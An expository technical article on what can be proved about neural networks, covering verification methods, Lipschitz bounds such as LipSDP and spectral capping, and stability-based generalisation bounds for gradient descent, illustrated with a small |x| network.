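# Provable bounds on neural networks: weight stability, monotone training error and generalisation

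## What can be proved about a neural network without running it?

A provable bound on a neural network is a limit on its behaviour that follows mathematically from stated assumptions, and it holds only when those assumptions do. Testing, by contrast, covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Researchers have proved bounds on how far a network's output can move, what happens to the network during training, and how often the trained network will be wrong on new data. Some of these bounds are tight enough to use, but many are far too loose to be informative.

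### A function with adjustable weights

A neural network is a function f(x; w). The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the weights w are the numbers that training adjusts. Most networks compute in layers. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases (also counted as part of w), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of methods for certifying networks, uses a stack of such layers as its standard case, with no relu after the last. In a classifier, the last layer gives one score per class and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

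The absolute value function makes a good miniature:

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) uses a small network to show how a standard bound on the change in a network's output can be too large. The network has one input, two hidden units (intermediate values between input and output) and no biases. The weights into the hidden units are 1 and −1, and both weights out of them are 1. Each hidden unit applies relu, which replaces negative numbers with 0. An input of 3 gives hidden values 3 and 0 and an output of 3, and an input of −3 gives hidden values 0 and 3 and the same output. We can prove without running the network that its output is never negative for any real input, because relu never returns a negative number and both outgoing weights are positive.

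Training sets the weights from n examples, each a pair of an input and the right answer. A loss function assigns a penalty to the network's answer on each example, and the training loss L(w) is the average penalty. Gradient descent lowers it by repeated small steps,

w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇L(w_t),

where the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest and the learning rate η scales the step. Large networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent, which saves time by computing each gradient on one example or a small batch.

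Training error is the fraction of the n examples that the network gets wrong, and it can rise while the training loss falls. Suppose there are two examples with two possible answers each, and the loss on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If a training step changes that probability from 0.51 to 0.49 on the first example and from 0.01 to 0.40 on the second, the mean training loss drops from about 2.64 to 0.81. The training error rises from one half to one, because the first probability falls below one half and the second remains below it.

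Users of a network usually care about its population error, the expected error on a fresh example from the distribution that produced the training data. Nobody can compute this directly in the standard setting, because the distribution is unknown and the learner has only the sample (*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, 2026). The generalisation gap is population error minus training error, though *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) defines it as training error minus population error. Much of the literature states the same ideas in terms of "risk", meaning average loss.

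### Three objects of proof

A theorem about a neural network can describe the function the trained network computes, the training run, or the error on unseen data. The distinction matters because "all" refers to a different set of things in each case.

Once a network's weights are fixed, it is possible to prove statements about its outputs over a whole set of inputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form of such a statement, which is that whenever x lies in a set D_in, f(x) lies in a set D_out. In the best-known case, adversarial robustness, D_in holds every input within a distance ε of a given one, and D_out holds every output with the same predicted class. Another standard case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has five inputs describing the state of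 the aircraft, 300 hidden units and five outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly contest for verification programs, which still uses ACAS Xu as a benchmark. A typical theorem here is that for every aircraft state inside a given box of values, the network's advice stays within a permitted set. The theorem covers all of the infinitely many inputs in the box, and it does not depend on how the network was trained or how often real aircraft enter the box.

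Some theorems concern the training run, which is the sequence of weights w_0, w_1, w_2 and so on. A typical one says that if the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient cannot change faster than a constant β allows, then from any starting weights, every full gradient step with step size η below 2/β lowers the training loss until the gradient reaches zero. Other theorems cover a range of datasets. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the reachable set of weights, which contains every result that training could produce under an allowed set of changes to the training data. Neither theorem implies that the trained network performs well.

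The usual theorem about error on unseen data holds only with a stated probability. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives the common form, in which, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training examples, the population error is at most the training error plus a penalty for complexity. With δ = 0.05, the bound may fail for up to one training set in twenty, and the theorem provides no way to tell whether a particular training set is one of those. The bound also applies only to the average error over inputs. A population error of 1 per cent is compatible with failure on any particular input, whereas a theorem about the finished function would cover that input if it lay in D_in.

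These objects are separate, but a result about one can help prove a result about another. Hardt and colleagues analyse the training run and show that changing one training example alters the trained network's loss only slightly. From this they derive that the generalisation gap is small on average.

### What "stability of the weights" can mean

Once training stops, a network's weights are constants, so changing its input does not change them. The |x| network, for example, has weights 1, −1, 1 and 1 whether its input is 3 or 3.1. (If a system keeps learning from its inputs, those inputs are training data.) People who ask whether a network's weights are stable under small changes to its input must therefore be asking one of two other questions.

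Stability may mean that the output changes little when the input changes. Moving the input of the |x| network from 3 to 3.1 moves the output by 0.1, and no pair of inputs gives a larger change in output relative to the change in input. This kind of stability is a property of the finished function. The Lipschitz constant K measures it, and is the smallest number such that the output never moves more than K times as far as the input.

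Weight stability can also mean that training again on slightly different data gives similar weights. Suppose the training set pairs input 1 with answer 1 and input −2 with answer 2. The network relu(x) + relu(−x), which computes |x|, fits both examples exactly. If the answer for −2 changes from 2 to 1, the network relu(x) + ½ relu(−x) fits the new data, with one weight changed from 1 to ½. This kind of stability is a claim about the training run. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (2020) calls it uniform argument stability, where the "argument" is the input to the loss function, here the weights. Sosnin and colleagues similarly distinguish inference-time certification, which deals with changed inputs to a fixed network, from training-time certification, which has to follow the whole course of training.

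Even the retraining question needs care, because different weights can compute the same function. Since relu(x) equals 2 relu(x/2), the weights ½, −1, 2 and 1 also give |x|. Two training runs could therefore end with very different weights and agree on every output. Hardt and colleagues compare runs that begin from the same weights. They care about the distance between the final weights only because nearby weights guarantee nearby losses when the loss is Lipschitz in w, though weights that are far apart can also give nearby losses.

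### How much running a proof takes

"Without running it" is strictly true of some proofs and a stretch for others.

Some bounds need only the architecture or the training rule, plus assumptions. Given β and η, one can state the descent guarantee before training. But β must first be established, and a relu network may not have one. The |x| network has none when it is trained with a squared loss on a single example with input 1 and answer 1. As the weight into the first hidden unit rises through zero, the slope of the loss jumps from 0 to −2, so no finite β covers all weights.

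Proving something about the function a trained network computes requires its weights but no test inputs. Many methods do, however, pass a whole region of inputs through the layers at once, which is in a sense running the network on a set of inputs instead of a single one.

Most generalisation bounds need the measured training error, which requires running the network on all n training examples. A validation set, a batch of examples kept out of training, would bound the population error directly, and it is still the obvious choice for someone who only wants a number for one network. Gastpar and colleagues reasonably argue that validation happens after the fact and gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises, while a good bound would predict the algorithm's behaviour across many conditions.

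If a network has few enough possible inputs, running it on all of them proves how accurate it is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 very small transformers (the architecture behind language models) trained to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Trying all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs gives the exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that exploits the internal structure of the weights guarantees 95.31 per cent with about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer. Shorter proofs guarantee less. With 2²¹ operations the guarantee is about 70 per cent, and in the worst variants it is 0.0003 per cent, which is too low to be useful. Understanding how the network works allows a stronger guarantee from a proof of the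 same length. Brute force is impossible for the |x| network, even though it is tiny, because its input can be any real number.

### Sound and complete methods

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a method for checking properties of networks as sound if every proof it produces is valid and every counterexample is genuine. The method is complete if, for any network, it finds a proof or a counterexample in finite time.

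The |x| network, which computes relu(x) + relu(−x), shows the difference. If x lies between −1 and 1, then relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0 and 2. This bound is sound because the output always stays within it, but the true range is 0 to 1. The bound is too wide because the calculation doesn't account for the fact that the two hidden units are never positive together. The method can therefore prove that the output stays below 2.5, but it can't decide whether the output stays below 1.5, although it does. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that incomplete methods of this type return "unknown" in such cases.

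If we split the inputs at zero, relu(−x) is 0 on the positive half and relu(x) is 0 on the negative half. The output lies between 0 and 1 on each half, so the bound of 1.5 holds. Splitting the problem and bounding each piece is called branch and bound. The method is complete for relu networks if the splitting continues until every unit is settled as on or off.

A complete method finishes in finite time, but that can be longer than anyone will wait. A layer of d relu units may need 2^d pieces, as Splittgerber (2026) notes in *ExLipBaB*, and Li and colleagues report that complete verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Ladner and colleagues describe a trial in which the contest's winning program had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about six image classifiers. Because it ran out of time on 2,994 of them, and on 14 per cent for the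 hardest network, the time limit made a complete method incomplete in practice.

Sosnin and colleagues reserve "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete and use "certification" for those that are only sound, while Li and colleagues call both kinds verification. Under either usage, a certificate is a computed bound that is guaranteed to hold, however loose.

Soundness is essential, but it is a property of the method on paper, and the program that implements the method may still have bugs. The 2026 contest deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and awarded 10 for a right one, but eight of the thirteen programs returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking its counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the worst performer, an early prototype, had 955.

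### Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

A deterministic guarantee always holds when its assumptions are met, while a probabilistic one can fail with some small probability δ. In a generalisation bound, the randomness comes from the draw of the training data. In randomised smoothing, which classifies an input by taking the network's most common answer across many noisy copies of it, the randomness comes from the noise that the checking program samples. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the result as a network that is robust "with a high probability", which is easy to misread because the smoothed classifier's robustness at a given input is not random. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the probability applies to the program's verdict, so the program must have a probability of, say, 99.9 per cent of refusing to certify an input that is not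 robust.

A deterministic guarantee can also be about a probability. Gross and colleagues, for example, bound average accuracy over random inputs. Their bounds hold with certainty, with no failure probability δ, because they chose the input distribution themselves (every sequence equally likely) and could reason about all of it. A generalisation bound needs δ because the distribution is unknown and the training sample might be unrepresentative.

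## How far can the output move when the input or the weights change?

### Multiplying the stretch of each layer

The standard bound on a network's Lipschitz constant K treats the network one layer at a time. Take two inputs, x and x′, and a layer that computes relu(Wx + b). The bias b cancels when we subtract one result from the other, so before relu the two results differ by W(x − x′). The length of that difference is at most ‖W‖ times the distance between x and x′, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Relu cannot widen the difference, because its slope is never more than 1. The next layer receives this difference and stretches it by at most its own spectral norm, and so on to the output. A network with L weight matrices therefore satisfies

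K ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) give this argument for fully connected and convolutional networks in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, and warn that the bound may not be tight.

For the |x| network, the product of the norms is 2, but the true K is 1. The first matrix turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long as x. The second matrix adds the two hidden values, and it stretches a change by √2 only when both values change by the same amount in the same direction. That never happens here, because the first matrix moves the two values in opposite directions and relu then sets the negative one to zero.

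The error compounds with depth. Taking the absolute value ten times is the same as taking it once, so ten stacked copies of the network still compute |x| with K = 1, but the product of the norms is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured the same effect in trained networks. They fitted ReLU networks with 20 units per layer to an artificial problem with two inputs. Because there were only two inputs, they could search a grid of points for the steepest slope, which gives a close lower bound on K.

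| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At ten layers, the product is about 1,100 times the slope Scaman and Virmaux found. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product is 3.62 × 10⁷, and they could not tell how far this exceeds the true value.

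A loose Lipschitz bound K gives a weak robustness guarantee. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) prove that a classifier keeps its prediction for every input within a distance g/(√2 K) of a given input, where g is the gap between its two highest scores at the given input. With a gap of 5, the guaranteed distance is 0.21 when K = 17.1 but only 0.00018 when K = 19,248.

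### Why the exact constant is hard to find

Scaman and Virmaux designed SeqLip, the third column of the table, to reduce this overestimate. For each pair of neighbouring layers, it searches for the on/off pattern of the relu units between them that lets the largest change through. The |x| network has four patterns. The slope is 0 if both units are on or both are off, and 1 or −1 if only one is on. The largest absolute slope is 1, so SeqLip is exact here. In deeper networks it still overestimates, because it multiplies one factor per pair of layers.

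Scaman and Virmaux also calculated how much this could tighten the bound at best. If each matrix has one dominant direction of stretch and these directions are random relative to one another, each ReLU layer lets through only about 1/π of the change that the product of norms allows. With five layers, the bound would then fall by a factor of about 100. The improvement in their trained networks was much smaller, a factor of about eight at ten layers.

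A layer of d units has up to 2^d patterns. SeqLip can try every pattern in layers of 20 units or fewer, but Scaman and Virmaux use a greedy search for wider layers. Fazlyab and colleagues object that a greedy search may miss the worst pattern and return a number below the true K, which would make the result an estimate rather than a guaranteed upper bound.

No known shortcut avoids this kind of search in every case. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing K exactly is NP-hard even for a relu network with two weight matrices. They construct a network in which every on/off pattern p can occur and the squared slope under p is a sum of squares, (h₁·p)² + (h₂·p)² + …, where they can choose the vectors h₁, h₂, …. Finding the p that maximises such a sum is a known NP-hard problem, so a fast algorithm for K would solve that problem too. Katz and colleagues had already proved in 2017, in the paper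 that introduced the solver Reluplex, that complete verification is NP-complete. Both results concern the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy. They also do not rule out fast methods that compute only an upper bound.

### Following a region of inputs

A bound based on K must hold for every pair of inputs, including pairs the network will never receive. For a question about only one region, propagating that region through the layers is often better. Interval propagation does this by computing a separate range for each unit. This is the interval arithmetic that gave [0, 2] instead of [0, 1] for the |x| network on [−1, 1], because it computes the hidden units' ranges separately even though both units depend on the same x.

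Stacking copies loosens the interval bound less than it loosened the product of norms. The second copy receives the range [0, 2], on which relu(−x) is always 0, so it returns [0, 2] again. The tenth copy also returns [0, 2], whereas the Lipschitz bound of 1,024 would only confine the output to [−1,024, 1,024]. But interval bounds can also become much looser with depth. At each matrix, the method multiplies the width of every incoming range by the absolute value of the weight, so changes that would cancel in the real network add up in the bound.

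Linear bound propagation keeps the link to x. Instead of two numbers, it bounds each unit between two straight-line functions of the input. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of relu(z) lies on or below the line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both hidden units gives

relu(x) + relu(−x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x terms cancel, and since neither unit can be negative, the method returns exactly [0, 1]. The method is not always exact. A network that computes relu(x) − relu(x) always outputs 0, but on [−1, 1] the best upper bound from this method is ½, because it puts a line above the first copy and a different line below the second. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1. CROWN is the best-known version of the technique. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) implements interval propagation and CROWN-style linear bounds in Lean, a proof assistant that can check the resulting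 certificates.

### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab and colleagues' own method, LipSDP, bounds K for all inputs at once but keeps more of the structure than a product of norms. Their idea is easiest to see on the |x| network. Let the input change by d, and let the two hidden values change by a and b as a result. The slope of relu lies between 0 and 1, so a lies between 0 and d, which means that a(d − a) cannot be negative. The second unit receives a change of −d, so b(−d − b) cannot be negative either. The output changes by a + b, and multiplying out confirms that

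d² − (a + b)² = (d − a + b)² + 2a(d − a) + 2b(−d − b).

No term on the right-hand side can be negative, so the output never changes by more than the input. This proves K ≤ 1, and the exact value is 1. Applying the same argument to each of the ten stacked copies gives a bound of 1¹⁰ = 1, compared with 1,024 from the spectral norms.

LipSDP searches for such proofs automatically. It gives each unit's inequality an adjustable multiplier (both multipliers are 2 above) and looks for the smallest K that guarantees the leftover part is never negative. This search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that standard solvers can solve to the global optimum. On handwritten-digit classifiers with five hidden layers, its bounds were tighter than those of SeqLip and one other method.

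The program's running time grows quickly with the size of the network. With one hidden layer, it took 5 seconds for 500 units and 735 seconds for 3,000. To handle 500 layers of 100 units each, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds together. This took about 12 minutes and reintroduced some of the looseness that the method is meant to remove.

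The original paper also contained a mistake in its most accurate version, which added inequalities that tie pairs of units together. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that these inequalities can be false, using a network with two hidden units that closely follows a cosine curve. The slope of a cosine reaches 1, but the faulty version would certify any K above 0. The versions with one multiplier per unit or one per layer are still valid, and the proof above uses only those.

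Researchers have since worked mainly on speed. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods in the LipSDP family remain much less scalable than the product of norms. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews ECLipsE, which works through the network layer by layer and needs no more memory for a deep network than for a shallow one. ECLipsE builds a valid solution to LipSDP's problem without searching for the best one, so its bound can be as tight as LipSDP's but no tighter.

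### Self-attention has no global constant

The product of norms requires every layer to have a finite K, but the self-attention layers in a standard transformer do not. Self-attention replaces each token (a vector representing a word or part of a word) with a weighted average of all the tokens in the sequence. The weight one token gives another grows exponentially with their dot product, so it depends on the input.

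Kim and colleagues prove that the slope of dot-product self-attention has no upper limit. In the simplest case each token is a single number x_i, and token i weights token j in proportion to exp(x_i x_j). If x_i is 0, every token gets the same weight and the output for token i is the average of the tokens. A small change in x_i shifts weight towards tokens with the same sign as x_i, and the output moves at a rate equal to the variance of the tokens plus 1/N, where N is the number of tokens. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10 the rate is 67, so raising the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 0.67. For 0, 100 and −100 the rate is about 6,667, and spreading the other tokens further raises it without limit.

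A bound is still possible if the inputs stay within a fixed distance of zero, but it depends on that distance. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) states that all existing upper bounds for standard attention need such a restriction. The restriction is easier to meet in a language model, because its token vectors come from a finite table, so there is a maximum distance they can be from zero.

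Layer normalisation usually limits the size of the numbers inside the network by rescaling each token's vector to a standard size. It has a similar problem, though, because it divides by the standard deviation of the vector's entries. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, gives the proof that layer normalisation stops being Lipschitz as that deviation approaches zero. Implementations normally add a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, which keeps the stretch finite. With a typical constant of 10⁻⁵, a single layer can still stretch a small change in its input by a factor of about 316.

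Kim and colleagues instead replace the dot product with minus the squared distance between tokens and use the same matrix for both sides of the comparison. This "L2 attention" has a finite K for all inputs, and their bound on K grows roughly as √N log N.

### When the weights change

Rounding a network's weights to save memory, or deleting the small ones, changes the function slightly. How much depends on the layers that come afterwards. Suppose one layer's matrix changes from W to W + ΔW while the rest of the network stays the same. If the layer receives a vector h, its result before relu shifts by ΔW h, whose length is at most ‖ΔW‖ ‖h‖. The later layers treat this shift like any other change in their input, so

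change in output ≤ (K of the later layers) × ‖ΔW‖ × ‖h‖.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) give this link as one reason to want a small K, since a small K also limits how much each training step changes the output. The bound for changed inputs does not contain the factor ‖h‖. Because of this factor, even a tiny change of weights can have an unlimited effect on the output if the inputs are unlimited.

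Raising the first weight of the |x| network from 1 to 1.1 changes the output at x = 3 from 3 to 3.3. The bound on this change is √2 × 0.1 × 3, or about 0.42. If several layers change, one can bound the total change by replacing the layers one at a time and adding up the bounds.

For deep networks the total becomes very large. *Path-metrics, pruning, and generalization* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) quotes an earlier bound of this type for fully connected networks. With ten layers of 100 units, layer norms of up to 2 and inputs of up to 1, the bound allows the output to move about 5 × 10⁸ times as far as the weight that changed most. Such a bound also uses the wrong distance between weights. The two equivalent sets of weights for |x|, (1, −1, 1, 1) and (½, −1, 2, 1), are a positive distance apart by any ordinary measure, although they give the same output.

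Gonon and colleagues instead compare the products of the weights along each path from input to output. Both versions of the |x| network have path products of 1 and −1, so their distance is zero, as it should be. They prove that the output changes by at most the sum of the differences in path products, times the largest input value or 1, whichever is greater. For the change from 1 to 1.1 at x = 3, this bound is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which is exactly how much the output changes.

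If the weights only shrink towards zero, as in pruning, two runs of the network are enough to compute the distance, even though the number of paths is extremely large. The theorem requires every weight to keep its sign. It covers many image networks but not attention.

### Training a network to have a small K

Because K is so hard to measure after training, one may prefer to limit it during training. Pauli and colleagues did this with the corrected LipSDP, but had to solve a semidefinite program in every round of training. Newhouse and colleagues use the cruder layer-by-layer bound, which needs little enough computation to be enforced at every step of training a transformer.

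The method relies on the Muon optimiser, which keeps the spectral norm of each update at or below the learning rate η. A matrix's spectral norm is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. AdamW, the more common optimiser, sets no such limit. One Muon step can raise a layer's spectral norm by at most η, so the training program only needs to reduce the norm by that much to cancel the increase.

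Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, already limits the spectral norm in a crude way. If it multiplies the weights by 1 − λη, growth and shrinkage balance at a spectral norm of 1/λ, and the norm cannot exceed that value. But it shrinks the small singular values in the same proportion as the large ones. Spectral normalisation, an older technique that divides the whole matrix by its spectral norm, does the same.

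Newhouse and colleagues' "spectral soft cap" mainly shrinks the large singular values. Computing singular values at every step would be slow, but a polynomial such as W − cWWᵀW changes each singular value s to s − cs³ without computing it. The cap then applies a second polynomial, which changes the new s to s + cs³. When s is small, the two changes nearly cancel. For example, if the maximum allowed norm is 1 and the learning rate η is 0.1, a singular value could reach 1.1 after a step. With c ≈ 0.159, the cap brings 1.1 back to 1.0 but moves 0.3 only to 0.2998. Newhouse and colleagues prove that for any learning rate there is a smallest c that keeps the matrix's norm within the limit, provided it starts within the limit, and that solving a quartic equation gives this c.

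They first compared methods on about 1,600 small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on 800 small transformers trained on Shakespeare. Muon reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW. In one pair of CIFAR-10 networks with the same accuracy of about 45 per cent, the network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, compared with 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay.

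Those figures use root-mean-square sizes, which divide out the number of entries in a vector. For an image of 3,072 numbers and ten output scores, they correspond to ordinary Lipschitz bounds of about 0.87 and 435. When Newhouse and colleagues attacked both networks on 2,000 test images, the capped network kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger. It was also less confident on clean images. The attack results come from tests and do not certify anything. An accuracy of 45 per cent is also low for this dataset.

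A transformer needs further changes before it has a finite bound. Ordinary transformers add each block's output to its input, so even a block with K = 1 can double the bound. Newhouse and colleagues instead take a weighted average of the input and output, with a small weight on the output. They also remove layer normalisation and scale down the dot products in attention, so that attention has K = 1 as long as its inputs have size at most 1. To calculate the bound, they work out how large the activations could become at each layer, then use these sizes to bound each attention block.

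A model with about 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare with 60 per cent accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, lower than the 1.47 of a published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. The larger test used transformers with 145 million parameters that predict the next token of internet text.

| Maximum norm per layer | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens | Largest internal value |
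|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| 8 (soft cap) | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |
| No limit (standard model) | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |

The model with a meaningful bound gets about half as many tokens right as the standard one. Matching the standard model took four times as much training text and raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. That bound is vacuous, because it allows an input change of 10⁻²⁰⁰ to move the output by 10⁶⁴.

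The bounds of 10 and 10²⁶⁴ both come from models trained with spectral normalisation rather than the soft cap. To save time, the program only estimated each spectral norm, and the layers exceeded their limit by about 10 per cent. A bound calculated from the nominal limit would therefore be somewhat too low, which matters because a certificate must not understate how far the output can move.

Newhouse and colleagues take the last column as a sign that the real K is much smaller than 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no number inside that model exceeded 160, far below what the calculation has to allow for. This is good evidence that the worst case does not occur on ordinary text, but weaker evidence about K, because a function can have small values and still be steep, and because an attacker would not choose ordinary text. The constraints did help in practice, since the constrained versions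 trained stably without layer normalisation, while the same architecture without limits on its weights failed to train at all.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies which functions a transformer with a Lipschitz limit can approximate, and cites Newhouse and colleagues for enforcing norms during training. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter estimates to future work and suggested borrowing from Fazlyab and colleagues, whose method, LipSDP, as published, covers feed-forward networks. A version for transformers would first have to handle attention.

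## How far can the trained weights move when the training data change?

A bound on how much a change in the weights alters the output helps with retraining only if we also know how far retraining can move the weights. Researchers can find this out either by deriving a formula from a few constants before training or by tracking a range for every weight through one particular training run.

### Uniform stability

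The first approach relies on uniform stability, a property that Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced in *Stability and Generalization* (2002). A training method has uniform stability s if, for every example z and every two training sets that differ in one example, the loss on z changes by at most s when we train on one set instead of the other. Bousquet and Elisseeff deleted an example, whereas Hardt, Recht and Singer replace one and average over the random choices made in training. We use the replacement version here.

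Uniform stability limits the average generalisation gap. The proof uses n training examples z₁, …, z_n and one extra example z′, all drawn from the same distribution. One network is trained on the n examples, and a second is trained on the same examples with z′ in place of z_i. The second network was not trained on z_i, so its expected loss on z_i is the expected loss on fresh data. The first network's expected loss on z_i, averaged over all i, is the expected training loss. Stability keeps the two networks' losses on z_i within s of each other, so the expected training loss and the expected loss on fresh data differ by at most s.

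The result holds on average over possible training sets, and it doesn't limit how large either loss is. For example, a method that ignores its data and always returns the same weights has s = 0 but learns nothing. The argument works for any loss, including one that equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. But the bounds on s below need a loss that changes gradually with the weights, so they limit the gap in that loss and don't directly limit the gap in error rates.

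### Two runs that differ in one example

Hardt and colleagues bound s for stochastic gradient descent by comparing two runs from the same starting weights, one on each training set. At every step, both runs pick the same position i at random and take a gradient step on their own i-th example. Let d_t be the distance between the two sets of weights after t steps, so d₀ = 0. K and β here describe the loss on one example as a function of the weights, so this K is different from the one that compares a network's output with its input.

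With probability 1 − 1/n, the step uses an example that both sets share, and both runs apply the same map, w − η∇ℓ(w). If the loss ℓ is convex (has no downward curvature anywhere) and η is at most 2/β, this map never increases the distance between two points. For example, with the loss ½βw² on a single weight, a gradient step multiplies w by 1 − ηβ, which lies between −1 and 1, so two values of w cannot move further apart.

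With probability 1/n, the step lands on the replaced example. Each run's gradient is then at most K long, so the step adds at most 2ηK to the distance. Averaging the two cases gives

E[d_{t+1}] ≤ E[d_t] + 2ηK/n,

and after T steps the expected distance is at most 2ηKT/n. With K = 1, η = 0.1, n = 50,000 and 50,000 steps, or about one pass through the data, it is at most 0.2. The loss moves at most K times as far as the weights, so s is also at most 0.2. For a loss between 0 and 1 that is a real restriction. After ten passes the bound is 2, which is vacuous for such a loss.

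Weight decay removes the bound's dependence on training time. With a penalty of ½λ‖w‖² added to a convex loss, each step multiplies the existing distance between the two runs' weights by at most 1 − ηλ, provided η is small enough. Each step also adds at most 2ηK/n on average, so the average distance never exceeds 2K/(λn). With λ = 0.01 and the other numbers as before, the weights stay within 0.004 of each other on average, however long training lasts.

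The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights. Where the loss curves downwards, as −½βw² does, a gradient step multiplies w by 1 + ηβ, so two nearby runs move apart even when they use the same example. The recursion becomes

E[d_{t+1}] ≤ (1 + ηβ) E[d_t] + 2ηK/n.

With ηβ = 0.1, the multiplier is about 10⁴¹ after 1,000 steps. For an initial disturbance of 2ηK/n, with the same n, K and η as before, the recursion gives an upper bound of about 10³⁷ on the distance.

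Hardt and colleagues get a usable theorem for this case by shrinking the learning rate to at most c/t at step t, for some constant c. The product of the multipliers 1 + βc/t then grows as a power of T instead of exponentially. They also use the fact that training on n examples will probably not use the replaced one until many steps have passed, when the learning rate is small. For a loss between 0 and 1, with c = β = K = 1 and n = T = 50,000, their formula gives s of about 0.013.

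This bound is better than the convex one, but much of the improvement comes from the learning-rate schedule. The rates 1, ½, ⅓ and so on add up to about 11 over 50,000 steps, while a constant rate of 0.1 adds up to 5,000. If no gradient is longer than 1, the weights can move a total of at most about 11 under the decreasing schedule, whatever the data. Practical training runs seldom cut the learning rate so fast.

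### Relaxing the assumptions

ReLU networks also break the smoothness assumption, since their loss can have kinks, which leave no finite β. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* drops smoothness but keeps convexity. The distance between the runs can then grow like ηK√T + ηKT/n, up to constant factors, and matching lower bounds show that no general theorem can do much better. In the example above, the new ηK√T term is about 22, compared with 0.2 for the whole bound in the smooth case. This term doesn't shrink as n grows, so collecting more data will not help unless the learning rate also falls.

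Other work keeps the smoothness assumption but requires the loss to be only nearly convex, as it is in wide networks. *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks without the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) studies networks with one hidden layer and smooth units. The downward curvature of the loss in these networks is at most a constant C divided by the square root of the width, so the multiplier 1 + ηβ becomes roughly 1 + ηC/√width. If ηC is 0.1 and the layer has a million units, 1,000 steps multiply the distance by only about 1.1.

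Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025) extend stability analysis to deep networks in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*. If the network's features at the start of training already separate the classes with a margin γ, the error on new data falls in proportion to 1/(γ²n), and the width needs to grow only slowly with n. The constant multiplying 1/(γ²n) can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The result requires smooth units, and the margin condition is hard to check for a real dataset.

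### An interval around every weight

A formula has to cover every dataset and every loss that share the same constants. The computed approach works with one dataset and one network, and it can handle relu units without a β. Sosnin and colleagues call their version Abstract Gradient Training. They fix the starting weights, the order of the training examples, and settings such as η, then choose which changes to the data to allow. An attacker might alter up to m examples by a limited amount, or up to m examples might be deleted or replaced with arbitrary new ones.

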